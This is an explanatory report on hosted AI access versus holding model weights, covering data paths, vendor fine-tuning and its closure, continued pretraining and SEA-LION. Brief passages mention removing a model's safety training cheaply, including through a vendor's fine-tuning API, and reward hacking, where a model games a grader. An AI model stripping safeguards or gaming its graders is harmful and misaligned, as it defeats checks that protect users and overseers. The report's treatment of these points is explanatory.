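# What states and developers give up by using hosted frontier models instead of holding the weights

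## Hosted access, dedicated capacity and holding the weights

An AI language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A computer combines the weights with a user's text to produce an answer. Whoever has the file and enough hardware can run the model, copy it and change it. Most users of the strongest models have only hosted access, which means the model runs on machines that its developer or a cloud partner controls. Customers' software sends requests and receives answers through an interface called an API. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models mostly work this way. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

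Governments now see the difference between using a hosted model and holding its weights as a question of national independence. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what large American companies sell to states as "sovereign AI". It describes OpenAI as selling access rather than ownership. OpenAI will adapt its models to a partner country's language and keep data inside the country's borders, but the country cannot inspect or modify the underlying model.

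### The path of a request

Suppose an official asks a hosted model to summarise a letter. The ministry's software puts the letter and the instruction into a prompt, attaches an account key and sends everything, encrypted, over the internet. Before sending it, the ministry can strip out names or decide not to send the letter at all. The ministry loses control of the letter once it is decrypted, which may happen at a third company. For requests to its US and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network firm, to decrypt the traffic within the chosen region.

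Filters then screen the prompt. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud, checks prompts and answers in real time for harmful content and blocks whatever exceeds the configured thresholds. Customers may have little control over the filters. Anthropic alone sets the scope and sensitivity of those on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

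A prompt that passes the first filters goes to the accelerators, the specialised chips that hold the weights in memory. The model computes its activations, the intermediate numbers between input and answer, and builds the answer piece by piece. The host controls this step completely. The customer chooses a model by name and sets a few options, but cannot see the weights or activations. The letter is not stored in the weights, which stay the same from one request to the next, but it can leave traces elsewhere. For example, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results on the chips' local storage for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating work. The host then runs the answer through a second set of filters before sending it.

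The host also decides, within the contract, what to log. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their prompts and answers out of these logs, but OpenAI decides who qualifies and reserves the right to exclude particular models later. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a stricter rule for the company's most capable models, requiring logs to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them. According to Forrester, this rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had negotiated. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request alone will miss it.

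Many regulated companies found that hard to accept, and both vendors have since designed a compromise. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, while the vendor's automated systems search them for patterns. Anthropic's version sends the resulting flags to the customer, with no need for review by Anthropic staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which OpenAI receives a limited signal about the type of activity, but not the text. The customer has custody of the logs, but it doesn't control the service, because the vendor can still act on what its systems detect.

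Buying through a cloud partner changes who may read a customer's prompts. Microsoft does not pass prompts to OpenAI, but its own AI reviewers may examine a sample of suspicious traffic, and authorised employees may read what those systems flag. Similarly, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, stores Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers, and does not share it with Anthropic. AWS may also suspend a customer who breaks the terms or fails to answer its questions.

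Then the answer travels back to the ministry, which regains control and can check it, file it or throw it away.

### Five arrangements

Vendors offer several ways to give customers control over part of this path. The table lists five arrangements, from least customer control to most. "Host" means the company that runs the machines, either the developer or its cloud partner.

| Arrangement | Who can read the data | Who can change the model | Who can look inside it | Who can switch it off |
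|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Host's automated systems, and its staff in some cases | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor or cloud partner |
| Dedicated capacity | Same as the public API, unless the contract differs | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor or cloud partner |
| Managed fine-tuning | Same, and the host also holds the training examples | Vendor, using the customer's examples | Vendor | Vendor or cloud partner; the customer can delete its own version |
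| Vendor-run copy on site | Customer | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor or customer |
| Holding the weights | Holder | Holder | Holder | Holder |

Dedicated capacity is vendor-controlled hardware reserved for one customer. The customer can expect steadier speed because it doesn't compete with others for machines. The reservation by itself does not give the customer control of the filters, logs or weights. Anthropic's retention rules, for instance, apply wherever a customer buys the model.

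Managed fine-tuning may give a customer some influence over the model's behaviour. The vendor trains the model further on the customer's data and keeps the resulting weights. It often uses LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Microsoft reserves a fine-tuned model for the customer whose data was used to train it, and that customer can delete it. Microsoft can also run a safety evaluation that marks the model as deployable or not. The customer may lose some confidentiality, since fine-tuning jobs at OpenAI do not qualify for zero data retention and the stored data stays until someone deletes it.

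A customer that runs a copy of a model in its own building still lacks much of the control that ownership would give. Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a version of Gemini that runs on the customer's premises and keeps all the customer's data there. The customer buys and maintains a server of an exact specification, with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, and a Google technician installs the software. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, sealed software environments designed to keep even the server's owner from reading their memory. The server must also keep a constant internet connection to Google, which uses it to verify that nobody has altered the software. If the verification signal stops for more than 30 minutes, Google's system shuts the model down until contact returns. Google advertises the design as protecting both the model weights and the customer's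 prompts.

The choice of model is also narrow, since in mid-2026 this product ran only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from the previous year. Google also sells an air-gapped version, which is physically cut off from outside networks. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists Singaporean government agencies among the early users of on-site Gemini.

Only holding the weights puts all four powers in the same hands, and even then a holder who rents machines depends on their owner. For example, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model, in July 2026. Doubleword offered it through an API but retired it on October 30 and now recommends another model, according to its page *Inkling-NVFP4*. Doubleword's customers had to switch to another model or provider, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using Inkling.

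A customer without the weights stands to lose up to eight things:

- **Fine-tuning:** the customer can train the model only by the methods the vendor offers, and only for as long as the vendor offers them.
- **New languages and fields:** a team cannot give the model continued pretraining, which means further training on large amounts of raw text, unless the vendor opens a way to do it.
- **Interpretability and safety research:** outsiders without white-box access, meaning access to internals such as activations, gradients or weights, can study little more than the model's answers.
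- **Data residency:** a government cannot be sure that data will stay in its territory and beyond the reach of foreign courts.
- **Latency:** a robot or vehicle has to wait for the network, and loses the model when the connection drops.
- **Air-gapped use:** a laboratory whose computers have no outside connection cannot send a request at all.
- **Military and intelligence work:** an armed service has to work within the vendor's usage rules, or persuade the vendor to change them.
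- **Continuity of access:** a vendor or its government can withdraw a model at short notice, as the US government showed with its order of June 2026 against Anthropic's newest models.

### Why developers keep the weights

Misuse is the reason developers give most often in public for withholding weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit it, repair its safeguards, cut off an abuser or retire the model, but can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can also train the safeguards away. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model therefore reveals little about altered versions.

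Hosting a model does not fully protect its safeguards. The same paper cites researchers who removed safeguards from a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning API. Toh and Jain reply that a vendor can detect such an attack and revoke the result, which seems right, though it depends on the vendor noticing. They also accept that open weights have real benefits, including private deployment, independent auditing and less dependence on a few suppliers, but they object to releasing the weights of the most capable models.

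Theft of the weights would take away the same powers without the developer's consent, which is why Google's on-site product uses sealed machines. Developers also have a financial reason to withhold weights, because publishing them under a permissive licence lets any company with enough chips sell the same model. Thinking Machines accepted this with Inkling and sells a fine-tuning service alongside the free weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* describes the release as a bet that companies want a model they can customise rather than rent. According to the article, Murati, who heads the company, worked at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse, and Thinking Machines may not release its later models openly.

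### Why buyers accept hosting

The strongest models are hosted, and for many buyers that decides the choice. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling with rival models as of July 2026. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, Inkling scored 54.3%, the best open-weight model in the comparison (GLM 5.2, from China) scored 62.1%, and the hosted Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, their text-only scores were 29.7%, 40.1% and 53.3%, respectively.

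But how much a buyer gives up by choosing open weights depends heavily on the job. GLM 5.2 came within two points of Fable 5 on a test of work in a computer terminal, and Inkling beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of following instructions. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, argues that many countries have yet to work out which of their uses need frontier models and which need only "good enough" AI. It adds that even countries with good open models may want assured access to the best models for a few purposes.

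Hosted models also improve without any effort from the customer. Anthropic lists Fable 5 from June 9, Fable 5.1 from August 31 and Fable 5.2 from November 9, 2026, and a customer could move from one to the next without buying hardware. The holder of an open-weight model has to obtain, test and install each new model, and own or rent the machines to run it.

### What holding the weights demands

Running Inkling at normal speed requires holding all its weights in accelerator memory. It has 975 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, which take up 975 GB at one byte each. Inkling uses only 41 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word), but it uses a different selection for each token, from 256 groups of weights in each of its specialised layers.

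NVIDIA's B300, a current data-centre chip, has 288 GB of memory, so the 975 GB of weights need four chips. Four chips hold 1,152 GB, which leaves 177 GB for the activations and a running store of the text so far. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, estimates that a single short request at this precision needs 1,038 GB in total, which still fits. Long documents and many simultaneous users increase the memory needed. The older H200 has 141 GB, so the weights alone need seven chips, and a short request needs eight by Spheron's estimate.

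The hardware cost of running a model depends partly on the numerical precision of its weights. Thinking Machines distributes Inkling in a full version, which uses two bytes per parameter, and a compressed version, which stores most parameters in about half a byte. The full version needs at least 2 TB of memory, or eight B300s. The compressed version needs at least 600 GB and can run on four B300s or eight H200s, the same number of H200s as in Google's on-site server. These are the minimums for running one copy, and the set-ups in NVIDIA's *Inkling NVFP4* use eight chips even for the compressed version.

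A buyer can spend less by choosing a smaller model. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) lists the compressed version of the 276-billion-parameter Inkling-Small on eight rented chips of a cheaper type for a total of $22 an hour. Running it continuously would cost about $193,000 a year, excluding staff wages.

Nobody outside the companies can do this arithmetic for the leading closed models, because the developers do not publish the models' sizes. For example, *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* lists the parameter count and architecture of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models as undisclosed. A government that wanted to hold such a model could not tell from public information how many chips to buy.

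## Fine-tuning through the vendor: OpenAI's service and its closure

A buyer who cannot get a model's weights can sometimes pay the vendor to change them. OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a self-serve product, so a developer could start a training job without negotiating a contract. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes a 2025 report in which OpenAI compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored one. OpenAI began closing the service in May 2026.

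### Training on examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer trains the model on examples of good answers. Suppose a ministry wants a model to draft replies to citizens' letters in its house style. It collects old letters, pairs each with a good reply, and puts the pairs in a text file. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the file must hold at least 10 examples, and 50 carefully written ones are a sensible start. If 50 make no difference, OpenAI advises rethinking the task before adding more.

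The ministry uploads the file, picks a base model and starts the job. The training program gives the model each letter and compares its predictions with the ministry's reply, one token at a time. In the standard method, the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token in the reply. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 1 gives zero. After each batch of examples, the program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

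OpenAI let customers set three options: the number of passes through the training file (called epochs), the number of examples in each batch, and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights. A sample job in OpenAI's guide made ten passes over a tiny file and took about 15 minutes. After each pass, OpenAI saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and let the customer use the last three. An earlier checkpoint could be better than the final one if the later passes had only taught the model to memorise the examples.

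The finished model got its own name, which the customer used in API requests. Tuning was attractive partly because a tuned model needs fewer instructions in each prompt. OpenAI reported that Indeed, a job-search company, tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and cut the length of its prompts by 80%. Indeed's monthly messages to job seekers rose from fewer than one million to about 20 million.

OpenAI also offered direct preference optimisation, in which the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one.

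### Training on scores

OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning for tasks whose answers are easier to check than to write. The customer supplied prompts and a grader, a program that gave each answer a score from 0 to 1. The graders OpenAI listed could look for an exact match with a reference answer, measure how similar two texts were, run the customer's own Python code, or use another model to score the answer.

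OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* works through an example about a fictional company's security policy. The model has to answer each question with "yes", "no" or "needs review" and explain why. One grader checks the label, a second model scores the explanation, and each counts for half of the total score. An explanation worth 0.75 therefore gives a total of 0.875 with the correct label and 0.375 with the wrong one.

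During training, OpenAI's system samples several answers to each prompt and scores them with the grader. It then applies a policy-gradient update, which makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. Common versions of this update compare each score with the average for that prompt. Suppose the model gives four answers, one scoring 0.875 and three scoring 0.375. The average is 0.5, so the best answer gets an adjustment of +0.375 and each of the others gets −0.125. If all four answers score zero, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

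OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* warns that a model that never gets a task right cannot improve at it through reinforcement fine-tuning. The method can make an occasional success reliable, but it is a poor way to teach a model a language it hardly knows, a task that calls for continued pretraining.

The result also depends on the grader. A model can learn to produce answers that score well without doing the job, which is known as reward hacking. Microsoft (2026), which sells the same kind of training, tells customers to watch for scores that rise while the answers get visibly worse. For example, a model might call the wrong software tool in a format that still passes the grader's pattern check.

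OpenAI's public guide offers reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025. According to youngju.dev (2026), a developer's blog, OpenAI announced a private test with GPT-5 in October 2025. Customers had to verify their organisation. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post for safety researchers, reports that verification required uploading photographs of someone's identity document and face, and that approval came immediately.

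### Changing a model with LoRA

A large model keeps most of its weights in big tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W' = W + BA

A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67.1 million numbers. At rank 16, LoRA trains two smaller matrices, B (8,192 rows by 16 columns) and A (16 rows by 8,192 columns). Each holds 131,072 numbers, so LoRA trains 262,144 in total, or 0.39% of the original count. At two bytes per number, the add-on takes up about half a megabyte, compared with 134 megabytes for the original matrix.

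When the model runs, A reduces 8,192 incoming numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 into 8,192 corrections to the original output. The corrections can therefore vary in only 16 independent directions. A higher rank allows more directions but requires training more numbers. Rank 64, for instance, would require training 1,048,576 numbers, or 1.56% of the original count.

LoRA suits a host with many customers, because the host can keep one copy of the large model in memory and load a small add-on for each customer. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* confirms that the company uses LoRA, which it applies to some of the same models OpenAI fine-tunes. That doesn't show what OpenAI does on its own machines. OpenAI's guides to supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning explain what the customer supplies and that the weights change, but not whether OpenAI trains all of them or a small add-on.

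### What a weight holder can choose

OpenAI let customers choose what the model should learn but controlled most of the training method itself. The table compares the customers' choices with those open to someone who holds a model's weights.

| Choice | Customer of OpenAI's service | Weight holder |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function | One of three training methods, with the customer's own grader in reinforcement fine-tuning | Anything the holder can write in code |
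| Layers trained | No choice | Any or all |
| Base model | A short list of OpenAI models | Any model whose weights the holder has |
| Safety training | OpenAI screens the data and can block the result | The holder can keep, change or remove it |
| Intermediate checkpoints | The last three or the best three, for use on OpenAI's platform | As many as the holder has room to store |
| Export | No download in OpenAI's guides | The holder can copy the model to any suitable machine |

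Control over the loss function and layers matters most to a team with unusual needs. For example, fine-tuning on one task can make a model worse at others. A team that holds the weights can limit this by adding a loss term that penalises drifting too far from the original model's answers, or by leaving some layers unchanged. A ministry that only wants replies in its house style would probably not need these options.

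OpenAI's safety checks could get in the way of legitimate work. After reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including violence, hate and instructions for self-harm, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. A model that a police unit trains on real threats might fail these checks. But the same checks can stop a customer from deliberately building a harmful model.

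Export matters most after training, because a customer who cannot export the model can use it only as long as the vendor runs it. Even if the vendor handed over a LoRA add-on, the customer would still need the original model, because the add-on's matrices, B and A, contain only the changes to the original weights, W.

Holding the weights also has drawbacks for fine-tuning. The holder needs staff who can run the training, and even a well-tuned open-weight model may be worse at a hard task than a hosted model that hasn't been tuned for it.

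### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI is closing the service in three steps. On May 7, 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2 it cut off organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. On January 6, 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers.

Models that customers have already tuned will keep working until their base models shut down. If the ministry finished tuning GPT-4.1 mini on January 5, 2027, it would get nine days of use, because OpenAI plans to shut down the base model on January 14. The ministry could not tune a replacement at OpenAI, which stops accepting new tuning jobs on January 6.

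OpenAI recommends that users of GPT-4.1 mini move to GPT-6 Luna, but Sawers reports that OpenAI will add no new models to the fine-tuning platform. The ministry would still have its letters, model replies and test questions. It could put the best examples into a prompt for GPT-6 Luna, or use all of them to tune an open-weight model. Either way, it would have to test the new system from scratch, and OpenAI is also retiring its evaluation tools.

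The ministry would also have had less warning than it might have expected. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. On October 14, 2026, it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI allows three months for specialised variants, but its examples are chat, coding and research versions, and GPT-4.1 mini doesn't seem to be one of those. The full GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also got three months, while GPT-5 got six. In its list of retirements, OpenAI gives no reason for the difference.

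Reinforcement fine-tuning may have ended even earlier. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer pointed out that o4-mini already had a shutdown date in 2026. The model is no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests the date has passed. Another customer asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired it. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, another thread there, a customer wrote that the closure hurt the main appeal of OpenAI's services.

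OpenAI leaves one way to keep using a model after its shutdown date. It says developers may "in some cases" be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team. OpenAI publishes no price, list of eligible models or minimum term, and does not say whether the offer covers tuned versions. The ministry could ask, but it could not count on OpenAI agreeing. Even with dedicated capacity, it could not train the model further on next year's letters.

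### Microsoft's longer timetable

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through Foundry, its cloud service for AI developers, and is keeping some of them available for longer. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee announced that support for tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would be extended until March 31, 2027 (davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). By June, Microsoft had moved that date to October 1, 2027. Under its June schedule, tuned GPT-4.1 models will also keep running until October 14, 2027, a year after the base models retire. Existing customers can continue training them until at least April 2027.

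This would give the ministry more than nine months of use instead of nine days, but only if it were already a Microsoft customer. It cannot move its tuned model from OpenAI to Microsoft, so it would have to train a new one. Under the June schedule, GPT-4.1 mini training closes to new customers on October 14, 2026, the same day OpenAI announced the model's shutdown. Unless Microsoft has since changed the date, a customer who first learned of the problem from OpenAI's announcement was already too late to switch.

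American agencies have slightly more time. Microsoft plans to keep even the ordinary versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini available in its separate cloud for the US government until October 14, 2027.

Microsoft also offers fine-tuning for a newer model than any in OpenAI's public guides. In May 2026 it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 out of preview and began offering it, with service guarantees, to customers it approves (Microsoft, 2026). But OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since releasing it in August 2025, and plans to remove it from its own API on December 11, 2026.

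Microsoft charges by the hour to host a tuned model on Foundry, even when nobody is using it. If the model goes unused for 15 days, Microsoft takes it out of service but keeps it, and the customer can start it again. A tax office that needs its model for two months a year would have to remember to restart it.

### Frontier Tuning and licensed weights

In June 2026 Microsoft introduced a more ambitious service. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes a managed training environment that the customer fills with its documents, procedures and tests. AI agents practise there on simulated versions of the customer's software, so their mistakes don't damage the real systems. The service produces tuned models, written skills and the software that coordinates them. Microsoft keeps all of this inside the customer's "compliance boundary", the part of its cloud where the customer's access and data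 rules apply. Only people who are allowed to see the underlying data can use a model trained on it.

Microsoft started with a private preview, in which its engineers work with each customer to define the task, set the tests and run the training. This gives customers more help than OpenAI's self-serve product did, but Microsoft chooses which customers can join.

In November 2026 Microsoft went further and began offering companies a licence to the weights of MAI, its own family of models, which they can adapt to their own work. Under this offer, called MAI Licensed Weights, customers may run the models only in Azure, as Dobler (2026) reports in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*, so they lack the freedom that usually comes with holding weights. Maldonado (2026), in *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*, adds that the model runs in the customer's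 own Azure account and that Microsoft does not publish the weights. A customer who disagrees with Microsoft over prices or terms would therefore have nowhere else to run the model.

The Mayo Clinic has negotiated a stronger position. Microsoft is building a medical model with Mayo, and Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* states that Mayo will own the model. It will run first in Mayo's environment, and Microsoft plans to offer it to other organisations later. Mayo brings clinical expertise that Microsoft wants to sell. Most governments and developers have less to bargain with, although a state with unique health or language data might negotiate similar terms.

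Sawers reported in May 2026 that companies could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. Sawers does not list the versions, and permission to tune an old, small model is worth much less to a buyer than permission to tune the latest one. Both vendors also remain free to end fine-tuning, as OpenAI did.

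### Do stronger models need less tuning?

OpenAI told customers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, so fewer jobs need fine-tuning, and that writing a better prompt is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. Sawers quotes Rinat Abdullin, founder of the AI consultancy BitGN, who broadly agrees. Abdullin thinks fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money and carries too much risk compared with giving a strong model the right context and tools.

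The argument is convincing for the ministry's letters. A model that follows instructions well can copy a house style from a page of guidance and a few samples. The ministry can change that page in an afternoon and keep using it when it moves to a newer model. Tuned weights work with only one model, so they become useless when the vendor retires that model.

The argument is less convincing for narrow tasks that an organisation repeats many times. The best recent figures come from customers who tuned Microsoft's MAI models and compared them with GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more expensive OpenAI model. Microsoft AI published all the figures in *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own*, an advertisement for its tuning service, so these customers are probably among its happiest.

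Optimizely, which makes software for testing web pages, gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. Tuning raised a Microsoft model's score on the coding test Mark-Bench from 66.1 to 83.6. Optimizely says the tuned model beat GPT-6.1 Sol at about one-fifteenth of the cost per successful result. AT&T says its tuned version of MAI Code 2 Flash, a small coding model, beat GPT-6.1 Sol at standard analysis of its 5G network at one-fiftieth of the cost. For more complex work, AT&T prefers the larger MAI Code 2. Alaska Airlines reports 91% accuracy in classifying aircraft reports, also better than GPT-6.1 Sol, but Microsoft doesn't give the OpenAI model's score.

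Woven by Toyota, which develops driving software, used a tuned model to fix code that violated an automotive safety standard. In cases where fixes from leading models had needed human rework, the tuned model's fixes were ready to use 44% of the time. The overall improvement may be smaller than this suggests, because the figure covers only those cases. If 30 out of 100 fixes from a leading model needed rework, the tuned model would produce ready-to-use fixes for about 13 of them, but we would not know how many of the other 70 it would have got wrong.

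Tuning also accounts for only part of the savings, because MAI models are cheap before anyone tunes them. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that the untuned MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality for about 40% of the price. Tuning can make a small, cheap model good enough to replace a large one on a particular job. None of these customers tested whether tuning GPT-6.1 Sol itself would have helped.

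Microsoft's human resources department reports that Frontier Tuning raised the share of tasks completed successfully from 13% to 87%. This figure is even harder to interpret because Frontier Tuning changes the models, the instructions and the surrounding software together. Some of the improvement, perhaps most of it, could have come from better instructions and software, which OpenAI recommends instead of tuning.

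Older results also show gains, but they aren't conclusive for today's models. Fast Feed's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise’s own version of OpenAI’s o4-mini* repeats two of OpenAI's examples of reinforcement fine-tuning, in which Accordance AI improved its tax analysis by 39% and SafetyKit raised its enforcement of content rules to 90%. Microsoft reports that Docusign, which handles electronic contracts, used tuned models to halve its cost per document and double its speed. A newer model with a good prompt might match the accuracy gains, but not necessarily the savings.

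Whether tuning saves money therefore depends heavily on the number of tasks. Suppose a project costs $50,000 and cuts the cost of each task from 15 cents to 1 cent, the same ratio that Optimizely reports. It breaks even after about 357,000 tasks. A ministry with 20,000 letters a year would need almost 18 years to reach that number, while a telephone company might need a week. If the vendor retires the model after a year, only the telephone company saves money.

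Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems, describing a similar split in the market. Voss says a few companies with their own training teams, such as the coding firms Cursor and Cognition, now train models more than ever, while almost everyone else works on prompts, tools and tests. The closure of OpenAI's service is hardest on customers with enough volume to benefit from tuning but no team to run it. They can still use LoRA to tune open-weight models, including OpenAI's own gpt-oss-20b, either on rented chips or through a service such as Thinking Machines' Tinker. But they would have to give up tuning OpenAI's hosted models.

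## Teaching a model a new language or field: SEA-LION and Amazon Nova Forge

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can teach a model a ministry's house style, but not a new language such as Burmese. Teaching a language or a large technical field takes continued pretraining on a lot of raw text, which OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning never included. AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds its SEA-LION models by downloading open-weight models and continuing to pretrain them on Southeast Asian languages. AWS sells continued pretraining of Amazon's own closed models through a service called Nova Forge.

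### Why new text erases old skills

Continued pretraining uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning, but it needs no prompts or model replies. Given a Burmese newspaper article, for example, the training program averages the loss over every token in the text:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, and the model predicts each token xₜ from the ones before it.

A model uses the same weights to produce Burmese, English and computer code. If all the new text is Burmese, the training program will make a change that improves the model's Burmese even if it ruins its English, because English errors don't count towards the loss. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *Forgetting in Language Models* with a tiny model that learned four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. Learning each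 new task destroyed its accuracy on the earlier ones.

The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing in text like that of the original training. The loss becomes a weighted sum:

L_total = (1 − α) L_new + α L_old

α is the share of the training mix given to old material, here English. Suppose a change to the model's weights would lower the loss on Burmese by 0.10 and raise the loss on English by 0.20. With no English in the mix, the change looks like an improvement. At α = 0.25, the weighted total loss still falls by 0.025. At α = 0.4, it rises by 0.02, so training avoids the change.

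A team can set α by choosing how much of each text to include, or by weighting the losses. It usually has to find a good value by experiment, and *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) warns that a ratio suited to one model size or training budget may not suit another.

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying even a small share of old text reduces forgetting, and that the variety of that text matters as well as the amount. In one experiment, a model forgot less when the replay data held one biography of every person it had learned about than when it held two biographies of half of them.

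Developers of open-weight models rarely publish their training data, so a team that downloads one may have no original data to replay during further training. Marek and colleagues found that text generated by the model can be used instead. They generated samples from a small Llama model before training it on Verilog, a language for designing chips. During training they penalised any change in its predictions on those samples, and it forgot almost nothing. When they instead replayed another developer's public data with the ordinary training loss, the model forgot more than it did with no replay at all.

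Replay cannot add capacity to a model that has none left. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, far more than usual for a model that size. Further training could then improve its Spanish only by making its English worse.

### How AI Singapore trains SEA-LION

AI Singapore built the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, partly because the licence for Meta's first Llama model ruled out commercial use. From the second version on, it started from other developers' weights. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) says AI Singapore switched because other developers had begun releasing models under more permissive licences, and because a government team limited to legally usable data could not keep up with the size of the leading models.

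*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version in the most detail. The team took Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained each on 200 billion tokens, with about 110 billion in Southeast Asian languages, 50 billion in English and 40 billion in code. They chose this mix after trial runs of 10 billion tokens each. The full runs took about six days for Llama and ten for Gemma on eight machines rented from AWS.

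Continued pretraining alone raised the average score on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own set of tests, by 6.05 points for Llama and 7.19 for Gemma. The Llama figure is probably too high, because the team started from a version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions but compared the result with the version that lacked this training.

The English text did not prevent all forgetting. Continued pretraining weakened the Llama model's ability to follow instructions, and the team had to restore it with millions of questions and answers. The team also merged several related models by combining their weights into one model. These included Meta's original Llama, which still had the skills that the new training had damaged. A customer of a hosted model cannot do this merging, because it requires the weights.

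Scores rose most where they had started lowest. The finished Llama version's score for language understanding, writing and reasoning rose from 15.40 to 43.61 in Tamil and from 51.50 to 60.50 in Indonesian. Gemma was already much better at Tamil, and its score rose from 52.28 to 58.82. Both models' average scores on a set of English tests also went up.

AI Singapore has changed base models several times since. For version 4, it trained Gemma 3 27B on about 500 billion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B on about 100 billion, according to *OpenSeal* (2026). TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. The regional text added only about 0.3% to that total. Anyone who holds weights can switch like this without a vendor's permission, but has to repeat the training on each new base model.

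The latest version, from September 2026, starts from two of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. The training text combined regional languages with reasoning problems, code and translated sentence pairs. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) gives these SEA-HELM scores, on a scale where random guessing earns about zero:

| Language | 30B: Nemotron 3 | 30B: SEA-LION | 120B: Nemotron 3 | 120B: SEA-LION |
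|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.23 | 10.61 | 4.98 | 31.35 |
| Filipino | 55.53 | 61.82 | 66.92 | 71.01 |
| Indonesian | 65.36 | 65.87 | 70.78 | 73.10 |
| Malay | 58.00 | 62.09 | 68.66 | 73.25 |
| Tamil | 22.50 | 33.14 | 21.83 | 56.35 |
| Thai | 62.90 | 62.60 | 56.61 | 68.66 |
| Vietnamese | 60.72 | 64.86 | 55.31 | 70.36 |
| Average | 46.89 | 51.57 | 49.30 | 63.44 |

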